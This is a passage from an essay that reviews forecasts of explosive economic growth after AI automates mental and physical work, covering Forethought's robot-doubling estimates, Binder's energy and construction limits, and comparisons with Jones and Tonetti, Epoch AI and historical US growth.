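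The essay also predicts that AI will take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully automate research, because most research isn't pure reasoning. It judges that reasoning alone is enough for six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, and for only one of the five most important. The prediction is plausible for medicine but a poor fit for mathematics and software, where AI was solving old research problems in 2026 while people still did nearly all the world's physical work. The claim about value doesn't depend on which happens first, because even a company that automated research first could probably earn more by selling AI labour to every other industry.

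### The industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes how physical production might accelerate after AI has automated mental work. At first AI would direct human workers, telling each what to do next and how to do it well. Forethought estimates that this could make workers twice as productive and organisations three times as productive. Former desk workers moving into manual jobs would double output again. Multiplied together, these gains give a 12-fold increase in physical output, which Forethought rounds to tenfold.

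That seems too high unless the workers also get more machines. Twice as many workers, each twice as productive, amount to four times as much labour. With the same machines and Epoch AI's exponent of 0.6 for labour, output rises by a factor of 4^0.6, or 2.3. A threefold gain from better organisation brings the total increase to about sevenfold.

In the next stage, robots build the factories that build more robots. Forethought expects the number of robots to double in about a year at first. In 2022, US manufacturing produced value equal to about half the worth of its buildings and equipment, so it could have replicated them in roughly two years. Better management by AI might make this two to four times faster. A second estimate, based on how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost, also comes to about a year, though Forethought gives it less weight.

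Robots would then get cheaper as factories made more of them. Judging by other industries, Forethought thinks the number of robots would have to double between one and five times for their growth rate to double. The table shows how long it would take for the doubling time to fall from one year to less than a week.

| Doublings needed to double the growth rate | Years until robots double in under a week | Increase in robots by then |
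|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 64-fold |
| 3 | 5.9 | 260,000-fold |
| 5 | 9.8 | 1 billionfold |

There are so few humanoid robots today that even a 260,000-fold increase would give only tens of billions. But the calculation assumes that cost trends from ordinary industries would continue for as many as 30 doublings, and that mines, power stations and chip factories would improve as fast as robots do.

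Forethought cites biology as evidence that doubling times of days or weeks are physically possible. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, which shows that complicated machinery can copy itself quickly. But animals don't have to purify silicon or print circuits. Forethought's last stage relies on nanotechnology to produce machines that work on a similarly small scale.

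### Energy, construction and materials

Damon Binder has made a more detailed estimate, which he discusses in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*. He uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to work out how fast all industries could expand together if labour were free. He estimates that they could double in size roughly every year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

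*The AI industrial explosion, part 4* shows that solar generation would hold back other industries, because it takes 1.6 years to produce as much energy as went into building it, compared with about a month for today's power sector. If energy were the only constraint, an economy like today's could therefore double every seven months, but one that ran on solar electricity could double only every 17 months.

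Binder also considers a minimal solar power system that could double in weeks. To double every four weeks, the system would have to generate the energy used to build it in less than six weeks, about 14 times faster than in the 1.6-year estimate. Designers might save some of that energy by making the panels less durable. In an economy that doubles every year, half of all equipment is less than a year old, so there is little reason to build a panel that lasts for decades. Binder therefore expects builders in a fast-growing economy to prefer cheap, disposable infrastructure. A 14-fold saving would still be hard to achieve, and the factories that made the panels would have to multiply just as fast.

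Construction time slows all such loops. Suppose an economy would double every year if new factories could start work at once. If each factory takes two years to build, the economy doubles every two years instead. A four-year construction time raises the doubling time to 2.7 years, and a ten-year construction time raises it to 4.6 years. Even long delays leave growth far above anything in history, provided companies start enough projects in the meantime.

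Permits that take years have the same effect as slow construction, but an outright ban on a mine or a robot factory can stop the loop in that country. Binder thinks competition would make such restraint unstable. A country that doubled its output every year would produce about a thousand times as much after a decade, and its rivals would find that hard to ignore.

Forethought leaves raw materials out of its growth estimates for simplicity. It argues that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used materials more efficiently or dug new mines. Binder doesn't regard materials as a hard barrier either. But even if materials don't limit the economy's final size, they could easily limit how fast it grows. Past economies grew by a few per cent a year, which gave people decades to adjust to shortages. If output were doubling every year, a shortage that took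 five years to fix would last as long as the economy would otherwise need to grow 32-fold.

Forethought's one-year doubling also requires people to reinvest nearly everything the factories make in more factories and robots. Jones and Tonetti assume that the US invests 20% of its output. At that rate, Forethought's manufacturing figures, including its two- to fourfold gain from AI management, give growth of about 20–40% a year before subtracting wear and tear. That is close to the 30% in Epoch AI's model, so much of the gap between the two forecasts could come from how much people choose to consume.

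### The forecasts and US growth so far

The table compares these forecasts with the long-run US average. That average and Jones and Tonetti's rates are for output per person, while the other rates are for total output. This makes little difference at the higher growth rates.

| Forecast or measurement | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| US income per person, average since 1880 | 2% | 35 years |
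| Jones and Tonetti, slow case in 2075 | 2.5% | 28 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast case in 2040 | Almost 10% | 7–8 years |
| Trammell and Korinek, with fixed land and 1% better technology a year | 20% | 4 years |
| Epoch AI's model, with robots under $10,000 | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Forethought and Binder, at first | About 100% | 1 year |

A few quarters of fast growth in total output wouldn't show that AI had begun to raise this average. A new data centre counts as output when a company builds it, whether or not the AI it runs ever makes anyone more productive.

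Output per hour is a better guide to whether AI is already helping people produce more. In Jones and Tonetti's fast case, income per person grows by more than 4% a year in the 2020s and by more than 6% in 2030. If that case is right, output per hour should soon grow much faster than its average of 1.9% a year since 1988.

Slow growth over the next few years wouldn't rule out explosive growth later. In Jones and Tonetti's slow case, an economy that will eventually automate everything looks the same for 75 years as one that never will. In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, the singularity follows the full automation of software research, which no company has achieved.

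Labour's share of income may be more informative than growth. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the share falls to zero if machines eventually do everything and rises towards 100% if some tasks always need people. In their data, it fell from 67% of US business income in 2000 to 58% in 2023. AI can't explain much of that fall, because few companies used it widely before 2023. If the share kept falling for many years, that would suggest machines were replacing people faster than new demand for human work could offset.
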